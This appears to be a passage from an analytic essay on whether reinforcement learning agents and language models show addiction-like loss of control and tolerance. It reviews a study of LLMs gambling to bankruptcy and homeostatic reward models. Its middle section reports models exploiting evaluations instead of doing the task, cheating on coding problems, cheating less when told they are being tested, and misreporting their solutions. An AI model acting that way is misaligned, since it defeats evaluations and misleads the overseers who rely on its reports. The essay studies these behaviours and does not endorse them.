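The simplest reinforcement learning agents have no intentions. The maze agent picks each action from its current situation without planning, so it cannot visit the bonus tile more often than it planned. A planning agent works out a sequence of actions before it moves, such as visiting the tile three times and then walking to the exit. A researcher can read this plan from the program and count any extra visits.

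Extra visits may only mean that the agent learned something on the way. If it discounts rewards by a constant factor γ per step, it has no other reason to change its plan. Suppose it can take 4 points or wait three more steps for 10. With γ = 0.9, the 10 points are worth 7.3 at the time of the choice, so the agent waits. It would also have planned to wait at any earlier time, because the extra delay before the choice reduces the value of both rewards by the same proportion.

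Psychologists often describe impatience in people and animals with a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward k steps away counts for 1/(1 + k) of its face value. An agent with this curve might have to choose between a reward of 4 right away and a reward of 10 three steps later. Ten steps before the choice, it values them at 4/11 (0.36) and 10/14 (0.71), so it plans to wait for the larger one. When the choice arrives, it values them at 4 and 2.5 and takes the smaller one. A programmer could use such an agent to check that a test detects broken plans. The agent is not compulsive in the sense used here, though, because it takes the reward it values most at the time.

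If an agent has separate policy and value networks, a researcher can also compare its actions with its value estimates. If the value network assigns a higher value to leaving the tile than to staying, but the policy stays nine times out of ten, the agent is acting against its own estimate. Policies often lag behind value estimates during training, so the researcher would have to show that the conflict lasts and is larger for the target reward than for a matched tile.

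A language model's stated intentions may not predict what it does. Eleos AI Research assessed Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic's system card (April 2026) and found that the model gave largely consistent answers about which tasks it preferred. Among harmless tasks, however, these answers only weakly predicted which ones it chose. The model tended to report preferring creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. Some gap between words and actions is therefore ordinary in a language model and does not amount to loss of control. A better test has the model commit to a specific limit, keeps that limit in its context, and records whether the model exceeds it.

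### Six language models at a slot machine

Gambling suits a test of loss of control because a player can set a limit in dollars. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 per game to play a slot machine. Four were commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-3.5-Haiku), and two were small models with public weights (LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B).

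In each round, the model saw its balance and the history of the game, and either bet or stopped. A bet won 30 per cent of the time and paid three times the stake, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. A player who only wants money should stop at once. In half of the games the stake was always $10, and in the other half the model could bet anything from $5 to its whole balance.

The researchers also varied the prompt with five optional additions: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint that there might be a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games with each of the 32 possible combinations under each betting rule, for 19,200 games in all.

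Three indicators describe the play. All of them use the ratio of bet to balance in round t, rₜ = betₜ / balanceₜ:

- Betting aggression is the average of rₜ over all bets in a game.
- Loss chasing is the average of max(0, (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)/rₜ) over the losses after which the model bet again. It measures how much the ratio rises after a loss, as a proportion of its earlier value, and counts a fall as zero.
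- Extreme betting is the share of bets for which rₜ is at least 0.5.

When the models could choose their stakes, betting aggression rose by 0.19 on average and extreme betting by about the same amount. Bankruptcy rose in every model:

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 stakes | Bankrupt with free stakes | Average rounds with $10 stakes | Average rounds with free stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
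| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

The rules account for part of this contrast. A player who bets $10 a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100. Even a player who never stops will last 100 rounds on average, because each bet costs an average of $1. The models stopped long before 100 rounds.

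Not every bankruptcy involves a loss of control. Gemini went bankrupt in 769 games where it could choose its stakes, and 320 of those games ended on a single large first bet. Staking everything on the first spin may be reckless, but the player has no earlier losses to chase.

### A losing streak with a constant bet

The loss-chasing indicator has a flaw that a short losing streak makes visible. The player below bets $10 every time and loses every time.

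| Round | Balance before the bet | Bet | Ratio of bet to balance | Rise in the ratio since the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | 0.100 | – |
| 2 | $90 | $10 | 0.111 | 11.1% |
| 3 | $80 | $10 | 0.125 | 12.5% |
| 4 | $70 | $10 | 0.143 | 14.3% |
| 5 | $60 | $10 | 0.167 | 16.7% |

This player never raises the stake but scores 0.14 for loss chasing, the average of the last column, because the ratio of bet to balance rises as the balance shrinks. To score zero, the player would have to cut the stake after every loss, from $10 to $9 and then to $8.10. After eight losses in a row, the same $10 bet would be half of the remaining $20 and would also count as extreme betting.

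The indicator does distinguish this player from a determined chaser. Someone who doubles the stake after each loss, from $10 to $20 to $40, scores 1.4. But the values in between are hard to interpret. The games with fixed $10 stakes are an imperfect baseline for the effect of a shrinking balance, because balances fell further in the games with free stakes. Lee and colleagues found that LLaMA's ratio tended to rise during a game, with an average correlation between round and ratio of 0.44 with free stakes and 0.11 with fixed ones. Some of that difference could come from losing more money. A cleaner test would compare the dollar amounts a model bets after a loss and after a win, at the same balance.

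The commercial models also reacted differently to streaks. Some raised their bets after wins, while others kept playing whatever the outcome. Neither pattern is loss chasing in the clinical sense, which requires the gambler to come back another day. A model that keeps no memory between sessions cannot do that, so the slot machine task can at most show chasing within a session.

### The freedom to revise a bet

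Lee and colleagues tested whether free stakes do more than permit larger bets by setting the same maximum under both rules. In one version, the model either had to bet $70 or could bet anything up to $70. They tested three commercial models at four maximum bets, with 50 games per condition and all five additions in the prompt. Bankruptcy was more common with free stakes in all 12 comparisons, and the difference was statistically reliable in ten. At the $70 maximum, the bankruptcy rate rose from 0 to 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini, from 2 to 56 per cent in GPT-4.1-mini and from 20 to 62 per cent in Gemini.

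Some of this gap arises because GPT-4o-mini refused to play at all in 64 per cent of the games with a compulsory $70 bet. Gemini played every game under both rules, so refusal cannot explain its result. When it could choose its stakes, it bet less per round ($48 on average, against $64.50), but it played twice as many rounds and bet more in total.

A stepwise experiment with LLaMA separated the freedoms involved:

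| Betting rule | Games | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stake is $70 | 100 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model names a stake once, up to $70 | 200 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model can revise its stake each round, up to $70 | 100 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model can revise its stake each round, up to $100 | 100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

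Choosing the stake only once made little difference to the bankruptcy rate. When LLaMA could change its stake every round, the rate rose from 5 to 85 per cent, although the average bet fell. Raising the maximum bet to $100 did not increase the rate further. Lee and colleagues conclude that betting again after a loss, not large stakes, causes the bankruptcies.

LLaMA may have kept playing because it could lower its stake as well as raise it. After losing a compulsory $70, a player has $30 left and must bet all of it or stop. A player who can revise the stake can make a smaller bet, which is easier to justify. In the main experiment, LLaMA bet again after its first loss in 94 per cent of games with $10 stakes and 95 per cent of games in which it chose the stake. But low stakes alone don't explain how long it played. With $10 stakes it stopped after nine rounds on average, compared with 28 when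 it could choose. None of the other fixed stakes produced more than 15 per cent bankruptcies.

The pattern resembles criterion 1, in which a person takes more of a substance, or takes it for longer, than planned. Each further bet may look harmless, but together the bets cost the whole balance. In the stepwise experiment, however, nobody recorded beforehand how long LLaMA meant to play, so we can't tell whether 16 rounds was more than it intended.

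### Targets that move

A second game, the investment game, came closer to supplying a plan, because half of its prompts told the model to set itself a target. In each round, the model could put money into one of three risky options or take a safe exit that ended the game. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, the options offered a 10 per cent chance of nine times the stake, a 25 per cent chance of 3.6 times, and a 50 per cent chance of 1.8 times, so each lost 10 per cent of the stake on average.

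The average bankruptcy rate across the six models rose from 19 per cent without a self-set target to 36 per cent with one. The increase was large in the commercial models (from 16 to 50 per cent in GPT-4o-mini, for example), but small in LLaMA and close to zero in Gemma. Telling the models to maximise reward had much less effect. For Claude and Gemini together, it raised the rate from 34 to 39 per cent, while a self-set target raised it to 53 per cent.

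A target changes what counts as sensible play, however. Suppose a player at the slot machine has $100, wants $200, and cares about nothing else. Betting $10 at a time, the player reaches $200 in about 26 per cent of games. Betting just enough to reach $200 with one win, or the whole balance if it is too small for that, succeeds in about 45 per cent, because the player stakes less money in total and so loses less to the machine's 10 per cent edge. The player goes bankrupt in the other 55 per cent, even though the strategy is sensible given the target. Models that set their own target may likewise go bankrupt by competently pursuing a bad goal. In one game, Claude was down to $66 and wrote that it wanted to reach at least $100 by the end, which gave it a reason to keep betting.

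The moving-target rate, the share of games in which a model raises its target during play, is better evidence because it compares the model with its own earlier statement. The rate averaged 49 per cent across the six models when they were instructed to set a target and 14 per cent when they were not. These figures included phrases such as "reach $150" that may not have been targets. When Lee and colleagues counted only explicit goals, the commercial models raised their targets in about a third of games with the instruction and almost none without it. For LLaMA and Gemma, the rate with the instruction was about a quarter. The near-zero rates without the instruction are unsurprising, because a model can't raise a target it hasn't stated.

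Each round also showed the model its previous target and let it set another, so a new figure may only mean that the model answered afresh, not that it broke a resolution. Timing matters too. Criterion 1 describes going past the point at which a player meant to stop, so a raised target fits it only if the player has already reached the old one. A player who plans to leave with $200 and raises the target to $300 while still at $120 has only changed a plan. In another analysis, Lee and colleagues counted a revision only if the balance had already reached the old target. The rate was still higher with the instruction in all four commercial models, which is the best evidence in the study for doing more than intended.

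A stricter test would ask the model once, before the first bet, to set the gain and the loss at which it will stop, and would never invite it to reconsider. In other games, the user would set the same limits. If the model kept to the user's limits but overran its own, that would show it can track a limit and stop at it, so the failure would be specific to its own intentions. If it overran both, poor attention to the context would be a simpler explanation than loss of control.

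### Reading and steering the bets

Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activations of LLaMA and Gemma at each decision. They first removed the variation in betting aggression at the slot machine that the balance and round number alone could predict. Two hundred features of the activations then explained 17 per cent of the remaining variation in Gemma and 11 per cent in LLaMA. In Gemma, they explained 6 per cent in games without a self-set target and 15 per cent in games with one. A prediction rule fitted to one game failed on the others, so it could not serve as a general detector of risky play.

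To test whether changing the activations changes the bets, they built a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations in rounds where it bet unusually cautiously for its balance and round number from those in rounds where it bet unusually boldly. At the highest dose, adding this vector made both models bet a larger share of their balance than adding random vectors of the same size did. In Gemma, each unit of dose added 4.6 percentage points to the share bet. Removing the vector's component from the activations reduced Gemma's average bet from 6.6 to 2.8 per cent of its balance, and LLaMA's from 21.1 to 15.9 per cent. In Gemma, the vector had a somewhat stronger effect after a loss than after a win.

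A vector built from the 200 predictive features did not change the bets. Lee and colleagues infer that the model uses different internal directions to represent risk and to set the size of its bets. A test in their appendix weakens this inference. They fitted the same prediction to the raw activations instead of the selected features, and the resulting vector changed Gemma's bets from 3 per cent of the balance at a negative dose to 21 per cent at the highest positive dose. The test did not include random vectors for comparison, but it suggests that the first vector failed because of the choice of features.

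These results help to explain how the models set their stakes, but they provide little evidence about whether the models can control their betting. A careful investor's brain must also contain something that determines how much to invest, and altering it would change the investment. To find a conflict between a model's judgement and its betting, researchers would have to identify a separate signal for the judgement that it ought to stop, and show that this signal is active while the model keeps betting.

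### What else could explain the gambling

Language models learn from text that includes many stories about gamblers, so a model at a slot machine may simply be continuing such a story. The first line of the prompt places it in a casino, and stopping at once would make a poor story. In their reasoning, the models often wrote about cold streaks and winning money back, and these phrases were more common when the models had set their own target. But the researchers counted the phrases with a keyword search that no human reader had checked. One of their own examples of loss-recovery language is GPT-4.1-mini warning against the temptation to recover losses with bigger bets.

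Two results limit the imitation hypothesis but do not refute it. The investment game's prompt does not mention a casino, but Gemini still went bankrupt in 51 per cent of its games without a self-set target. Lee and colleagues also added a worked example of either cautious or escalating play to the prompt. If the models readily copied the gambler in the prompt, the escalating example should have made them go bankrupt more often. That happened reliably only for Gemini with free stakes, which went bankrupt in 21 per cent of games after the cautious example and 52 per cent after the escalating one. Even this difference may be too large, because an error in the examples made escalation look slightly too profitable. The experiment also tested only whether the models copy an example in the context, not whether they draw on habits learned in training.

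Poor arithmetic explains more of the bankruptcies. When the prompt stated both the payout and the chance of winning, the models could work out that the game loses money. Among prompts with the same number of additions, bankruptcy was slightly less common when the prompt included these two statements. For prompts with three additions, for example, the rate was 28 per cent instead of 36 per cent. Overall, bankruptcy was more common with these prompts in the four models that the researchers analysed, but the two statements count as additions themselves, so these prompts contained more additions on average, and bankruptcy rose with the number of additions.

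Stating the conclusion outright had a much stronger effect. In another experiment with a $70 maximum, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once maximises expected value. When the models could choose their stakes, this reduced Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32 to 2 per cent and Gemma's from 15 per cent to zero. These two models had apparently not inferred this themselves, or had not treated making money as the aim of the game. Like many players in the planet game, they changed their behaviour once someone explained the situation.

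LLaMA's bankruptcy rate fell from 82 to 47 per cent. The remaining bankruptcies are the study's closest example of gambling against better judgement, because the reason to stop was in the context throughout. But that judgement came from the experimenters, and a small model can read a statement without applying it to the next bet, just as some players passed the quiz about the pirates and went on clicking. The study lacks a test in which LLaMA is shown the same balance and history in a separate conversation and asked whether the player should stop. If it reliably answered yes but went on betting when it was the player, its behaviour would conflict with its own judgement.

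The prompt strongly affected how often models went bankrupt. Pooled over four models that could choose their stakes, the bankruptcy rate was 11.5 per cent with no additions to the prompt and 59 per cent with all five. Some of the additions encourage play, such as the hint about a hidden pattern, which gives the model a reason to keep exploring. In the experiment with matched maximum bets, two of the three models never went bankrupt when the prompt had no additions. The two GPT models also never went bankrupt in the experiment on spelling out the conclusion, with or without the added statement. Behaviour that comes and goes with a few sentences of instruction is weaker evidence of compulsion than behaviour that persists despite instructions.

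The six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Lee and colleagues leave tests on the largest models to future work. Size alone does not explain the differences among the six, since LLaMA and Gemma have 8 and 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) but had bankruptcy rates of 72 and 5 per cent with free stakes. Age does not explain them either, since Gemini-2.5-Flash is among the newer models and had the second-highest rate. Finding out whether a current model gambles in this way therefore requires running the test on that model.

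### Conflict within a single answer

In the gambling experiments, researchers have to infer a conflict from a series of bets, but a language model sometimes produces both sides of a conflict in writing. A mild example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to BlueDot, METR reported in 2025 that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often "solved" tasks by exploiting details of the evaluation instead of doing the intended work. In one task, the model had to speed up a training script while leaving the resulting weights almost unchanged, and METR observed very high rates of cheating. When METR asked models about such behaviour, they answered that the user would not want it.

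When a model takes a shortcut and then, asked about the user's wishes, says that the user would have objected, its answer shows that it can recognise a departure from the designer's intention. The answer does not show that the model had a contrary aim of its own, as a person does who thinks drinking is wrong and drinks anyway. An employee who pads an expense claim also knows that the employer would object, but has not lost control. Even if the model disapproves of the shortcut when asked, it may not have made that judgement while it was working. A researcher could test this by asking the model to choose between an honest attempt and the shortcut before it starts, and then checking whether it keeps to its choice.

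Newer models cheat less, and some respond better to instructions. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of coding problems that had no honest solution, and on 20 per cent when the prompt told it not to cheat. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the instruction reduced cheating only from 45 to 37.5 per cent. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic as far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

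Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour more than a prohibition does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a task built to tempt models into a shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. A drinker who abstains whenever the family is watching has some control over drinking, and Fable 5.2 similarly appears able to avoid the shortcut. Fable 5.1 is the better candidate for compulsion by this measure, although it may simply not have used the information.

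peralice also found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported its solutions, stating numbers that differed from those in its code. Lying about gambling is a criterion of gambling disorder in its own right. For a test of control, it means that researchers cannot rely on a model's account of what it has just done, and have to compare the intention it stated beforehand with the code itself.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview card describes two long transcripts that more closely resemble failed attempts to stop. In one, the model had to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. It said it was giving up but kept trying, then settled on a trivial special case and reworked that approach 56 times. In the other, a software tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get round the fault. In the first transcript, the model said it was stopping and then failed to stop, as criterion 2 requires. But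 the user had asked for a proof, and the model had no other task to turn to. People do much the same when they say "I give up" over a crossword and pick it up again a minute later. A fairer test would give the model a second task of equal value and an explicit way to report that the first is impossible.

The most direct conflict appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which calls it "answer thrashing". During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth in its written reasoning between two answers to a problem. In the card's example, it repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 square centimetres and then wrote 48. It commented on the error ("I keep writing 48 by accident"), corrected it, and wrote 48 again. It then correctly derived 24 once more, but gave 48 as its final answer.

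Anthropic often found this behaviour on problems whose training data contained a wrong answer. The correct area was 24, but training had mistakenly rewarded 48 more highly. Researchers traced the answer 48 to an internal feature that promotes that number and was already active while the model read the problem. This supports the view that the model had memorised the wrong answer and that the memory competed with its reasoning. The company did not observe such distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to occur appreciably often outside training.

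Of the three standards of harm, writing 48 met only the training reward. It failed the designers' intention, since they wanted the correct area, and the model's own stated aim. Unlike the gambling models, Opus 4.6 had worked out the contrary judgement for itself and stated it several times before acting against it. The behaviour resembles a habit as animal researchers define it, because the problem triggers a practised response regardless of what the model has just concluded.

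It is less clear that the behaviour is compulsive. People who write last year's date throughout January also know the right answer and keep producing the wrong one, and this is not considered an illness. The Mythos Preview card supports this milder reading. In it, Anthropic reports that wrong training answers are not always the cause, since the newer model also thrashed over things such as variable names in code. Memorised sequences of any kind may be enough to cause thrashing. It appeared in roughly one in 10,000 of that model's training transcripts, about 70 per cent less often than in Opus 4.6. In most cases the model recovered and gave the right answer, although it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer.

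Past rewards had made 48 a likely answer, which also explains why it was so hard to avoid. Whether this excludes compulsion depends on what counts as valuing the result, and the transcript contains no sign that the model still valued it. A devaluation test could help to settle this. If developers told the model that 48 would earn nothing and it still wrote 48 while deriving 24, the value of a reward would no longer explain the answer. They would also need a matched problem with an equally well-memorised wrong answer, to find out whether the conflict is specific to 48 or occurs with everything the model has memorised.

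Luigjes and colleagues would also require a feeling of having to act. Anthropic's researchers found that an internal feature related to panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. But it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress, so its activity is not enough to show that the model felt compelled.

Loss of control has only a partial analogue in reinforcement learning agents and language models. A researcher can compare a planning agent's actions with its plan, or a policy's choices with the estimates of a separate value network, more exactly than a clinician can compare patients' behaviour with their resolutions. An agent with neither a plan nor a separate value network has no intention to violate. Language models can state a limit, exceed it and comment on having done so, and answer thrashing shows that a model can repeatedly write an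 answer its own reasoning has just rejected. But a stated limit is only weak evidence of an intention, and the gambling experiments never obtained a fixed limit from the models before play began. Loss chasing is easier to test for because it requires only a record of bets, but a model without memory between sessions cannot come back another day to recover its losses, as a gambler can.

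## Tolerance: needing more for the same effect

Someone who means to have two beers and drinks eight may have lost control, or may have developed tolerance, so that two beers no longer have much effect. *Controversies in Assessment, Diagnosis, and Treatment of Kratom Use Disorder* explains that a person meets the DSM-5 criterion for tolerance by either needing more of the drug for the same effect or getting less effect from the same amount. The wording in Drexel University's *Substance-Related Disorders* gives no numerical threshold for either.

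Both halves of the definition compare a dose with an effect, so a record of doses alone cannot establish tolerance. In *Diagnostic Criteria for Problematic Internet Use among U.S. University Students*, 55.6 per cent of participants said they needed more and more time online to feel satisfied. In focus groups, however, participants attributed their heavier use to easy access, such as smartphones with unlimited data, so increased use may reflect greater availability rather than tolerance.

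### Rising intake in rats

In 1998, Ahmed and Koob gave some rats access to cocaine for one hour a day and others for six. Intake stayed low and stable in the first group. In the second, it tripled over days, according to Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*. The rats with six hours also came to take more cocaine per hour, so the longer sessions do not account for the whole difference.

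Researchers call this rise escalation. *Explaining the escalation of drug use in substance dependence* reviews six explanations for it, and tolerance is only one of them. The others include the drug becoming more rewarding with use (sensitisation), its cues becoming more attractive, and drug-taking becoming a habit. The review also concludes that people with addictions escalate mostly by taking the drug more often and less by taking more each time, whereas a need for larger doses would suggest the opposite.

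Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026) tried to measure tolerance and escalation separately in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*. They gave rats a fixed infusion of cocaine on three occasions and tracked how far they moved afterwards. By the third test, 22 rats moved less than at first, which the researchers counted as tolerance, and 14 moved more. Both groups escalated their intake similarly. But the average response had not changed, and the researchers assigned every rat to a group however small its change, so chance probably decided some of the assignments. A rat may also become tolerant to cocaine's effect on movement without becoming tolerant to its rewarding effect.

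Other evidence does point to a loss of reward. Researchers can measure how much electrical stimulation of the brain a rat needs before it finds the stimulation rewarding. According to *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, this threshold rose in rats with six hours of access to cocaine a day but not in rats with one hour. The rise came before the escalation in cocaine use and correlated strongly with it. Since the stimulation is not cocaine, the result suggests rewards in general had lost some of their effect.

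### An internal level that follows the dose

Very little machinery is needed to produce tolerance. Suppose that a system has an internal level, which starts at zero, and that the effect of a dose is whatever the dose adds beyond that level:

effect = dose − level

After each dose, the level moves a fifth of the way towards it:

new level = level + 0.2 × (dose − level)

A first dose of 10 has an effect of 10 and raises the level to 2. A second dose of 10 has an effect of 8 and raises the level to 3.6, so a third has an effect of 6.4. To keep the effect at 10, the dose has to grow by 2 each time.

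| Dose number | Effect of a constant dose of 10 | Dose needed for an effect of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 14 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 28 |

The two columns correspond to the two halves of the clinical definition. After ten doses of 10, the level is 8.9. If the system then misses ten doses, each counted as a dose of zero, the level falls to 1.0, so the next dose of 10 has an effect of 9.

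Biologists call the same pattern habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) reviews it in animals, single cells and electronic circuits. The paper treats only two of its ten classical features as necessary: the response declines with repetition, and it recovers when the stimulus stops. Recovery distinguishes habituation from permanent damage. A circuit with a diode can habituate, so a machine can meet this criterion without feeling anything.

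Smart and colleagues also show that no linear system can habituate if its output never falls below zero. The model above is linear and gets round this because its effect becomes negative when a dose is missed. A nonlinear version avoids negative effects by dividing instead of subtracting:

effect = dose ÷ (1 + level/10)

Repeated doses of 10 now have effects of 10, 8.3 and 7.4, eventually levelling off at 5, and a missed dose has no effect. Keeping the effect at 10 still takes doses of 10, 12 and 14. An observer who saw only the growing doses could not tell the two systems apart, although the usual dose eventually has no effect in one and half its original effect in the other.

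### Reward as the satisfaction of a need

An internal level of this kind does not say what an agent will do about it. Homeostatic reinforcement learning connects the two. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near a preferred value, the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it reduces the body's need:

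reward = D(before) − D(after)

Here the drive, D, grows with the distance between the body's state and the setpoint. Suppose D is the square of that distance, the setpoint is 10, the state is 4, and each meal adds 3. The first meal reduces the distance from 6 to 3, for a reward of 36 − 9 = 27. The second gives a reward of 9, and the third overshoots the setpoint and gives a reward of −9.

This is satiety, which a careless tester could mistake for tolerance because the same meal brings less and less reward. Unlike a tolerant agent, which needs more, a satiated agent stops eating. The state falls between meals, so the next day's first meal is again worth 27. A tolerance test therefore has to compare doses taken when the agent is in the same state.

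In their cocaine model, Keramati and colleagues assume that the drug raises an internal variable towards its setpoint and that long use gradually raises the setpoint. Abstinence lowers it again. In their simulations, 23 hours without cocaine undo the rise in the setpoint from a one-hour session, but 18 hours do not fully undo the rise from a six-hour session, so intake escalates only with six-hour sessions. Because the body clears cocaine faster when there is more of it, an agent with a higher setpoint has to take the drug more often to stay at that setpoint.

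The model meets only half of the definition of tolerance, because the agent needs more to be satisfied but each dose becomes more rewarding. If the setpoint in the example rises from 10 to 14, an agent in state 4 needs 10 units instead of 6 to reach it, but the first dose of 3 is now worth 100 − 49 = 51 instead of 27. Rats with higher setpoints should therefore take cocaine faster at their peak and also press the lever for smaller doses. Keramati and colleagues found this relationship in data from 17 rats, whereas ordinary tolerance would predict that the heaviest users ignore small doses. The data compare different rats, so they do not show directly what happens to one rat as its intake escalates.

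In Keramati and Gutkin's earlier model, an agent can also develop tolerance by learning to counteract a drug's effect when a cue predicts the drug. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature, but when a distinctive cue came before each daily injection, the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent could respond to the cue by warming itself or do nothing, and it learned to warm itself because this kept its temperature closer to the setpoint. Since this tolerance is a learned response to the cue, a researcher who tests the agent without the cue would find no tolerance.

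### Why a fixed reward does not wear off

According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, a repeated reward loses some of its effect on animals. Most reinforcement learning agents have a fixed reward function, so repetition does not weaken their rewards. The time an agent spends on a bonus tile may still escalate during training, but only because the agent is learning what the tile is worth, not because it is developing tolerance. The drug bonuses in Redish's and Prasad's main experiments did not weaken with use either.

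A standard agent does produce the numbers 10, 8 and 6.4, but as prediction errors, the signal it learns from. This sequence results if the agent starts with an estimate of zero, receives a reward of 10 each time and corrects its estimate by a fifth of the error. The estimate behaves exactly like the internal level. To keep the error at 10, the designer would have to give rewards of 10, 12 and then 14. But the agent chooses actions by their estimated value, which rises as the error shrinks, so its preference for the reward grows stronger.

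Many training methods also rescale rewards, because neural networks learn badly from numbers of very different sizes. Dividing every reward by the same positive number divides every value by that number, so the ranking of actions stays the same. An action worth 3 still ranks above one worth 2 when their values become 0.3 and 0.2. Rescaling can therefore look like tolerance without changing the agent's preferences, as when a reward of 10 counts as 5 after the agent has met larger ones. PopArt, which rescales the values that a network learns to predict, also adjusts the network's final layer whenever the scale changes, so that existing predictions stay the same in the original units.

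Two side effects can still mislead a researcher:

- Some methods subtract an average from each reward as well. If episodes differ in length, this can change the ranking. A route that earns 1 point on each of three steps beats a route that earns 2 points in one step, but after subtracting 0.8 per step the totals are 0.6 and 1.2.
- Some agents choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in value. Under a common rule (softmax), a difference of 2 leads the agent to pick the better of two actions 88 per cent of the time. If rescaling reduces the difference to 0.5, this falls to 62 per cent.

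The weaker preference in the second case resembles tolerance to a drug, but the weakening applies to every reward alike, so a comparison tile would distinguish the two.

### Rewards judged against past rewards

Designers can build tolerance into an agent by making its reward depend on what it has come to expect. In *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022), agents learn from a weighted sum of three terms: the reward r, r minus the agent's current estimate for the action, and r minus a fixed aspiration level.

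The middle term produces tolerance. Suppose an agent learns from this term alone, with a learning rate of 0.2, and has a single lever. Each press gives a reward of 10 and leads to no later rewards. The agent's subjective reward is 10 at first, then falls to 8, 6.8 and 6.1, and settles at 5. To keep the subjective reward at 10, the lever would have to give 10, then 12, then 13.6, rising towards 20. The aspiration level does not produce tolerance because it stays fixed. It would if it rose with success, much as some of the language models that gambled raised their targets during play.

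Dubey and colleagues found that agents with these extra terms learned faster than standard agents and earned more actual reward in a wide range of environments, especially where rewards were rare or changed over time. The agents did worse when the aspiration level was too high or the options were too similar. A form of tolerance thus often helped the agents in these simulations, which agrees with the finding that healthy gaming enthusiasts show tolerance as well as addicted gamers.

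A shrinking subjective reward does not by itself make an agent take more. Suppose an agent can choose a dose of 10 with a penalty of 1 or a dose of 20 with a penalty of 5. It chooses the larger dose from the start, because the net reward is 15 rather than 9. When its internal level reaches 8, that amount is subtracted from both totals, leaving 7 and 1, so it still chooses the larger dose. An agent with a target effect of exactly 10 would take the smaller dose while its level is zero and switch to the larger one when its level reaches 10. Needing more for the same effect therefore requires both a level that rises with exposure and a preferred effect that the agent tries to restore. A homeostatic agent can have both. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the homeostatic approach to agents with deep neural networks, so the approach is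 not limited to toy examples.

Whether an agent can become tolerant after its weights are frozen depends on where the designer puts the level. In Dubey and colleagues' agents, the level is an expectation that the agent learns, so it stops adapting when learning stops. If the level belongs to a simulated body, it keeps changing. The agent can respond to these changes if it observes the level or remembers its past doses, and if it learned in training how these predict the next dose's effect.

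### Within a conversation and between conversations

A language model with frozen weights has no simulated body, but its context can record past doses. If a user praises the model twenty times in one conversation, the context still contains the first nineteen compliments and the model's replies when the twentieth arrives. The model could respond less to the twentieth, either because the earlier compliments make it uninformative or because people in its training text grow tired of repeated praise. Without saved notes, the first compliment in a new conversation should have its full effect again, so such a model cannot show anything like the day-to-day escalation that Ahmed and Koob saw in rats.

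A small comparison in Szeider (2026), *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, is relevant to whether such fading happens. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. They could also use a tool described as relieving processing strain, although it had no effect on the task. With each call, the models rated their own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used the tool.

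In all four models, the rating fell more after the first use of the tool than after later uses. The fall went from 1.80 points to 1.35 in Grok 4, and from 0.50 to 0.35 in GPT-5.1. None of these differences was statistically significant, and all four would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The pattern is consistent with tolerance, but there are simpler explanations. The relief often lasted for several calls, so a later use may have started from a lower rating with less room to fall. The models also had evidence that their submissions still failed after they used the tool, which is a good reason for later uses to have less effect. Szeider never varied the dose, and the ratings followed the wording of the tool's description, so they may not measure any effect beyond that wording.

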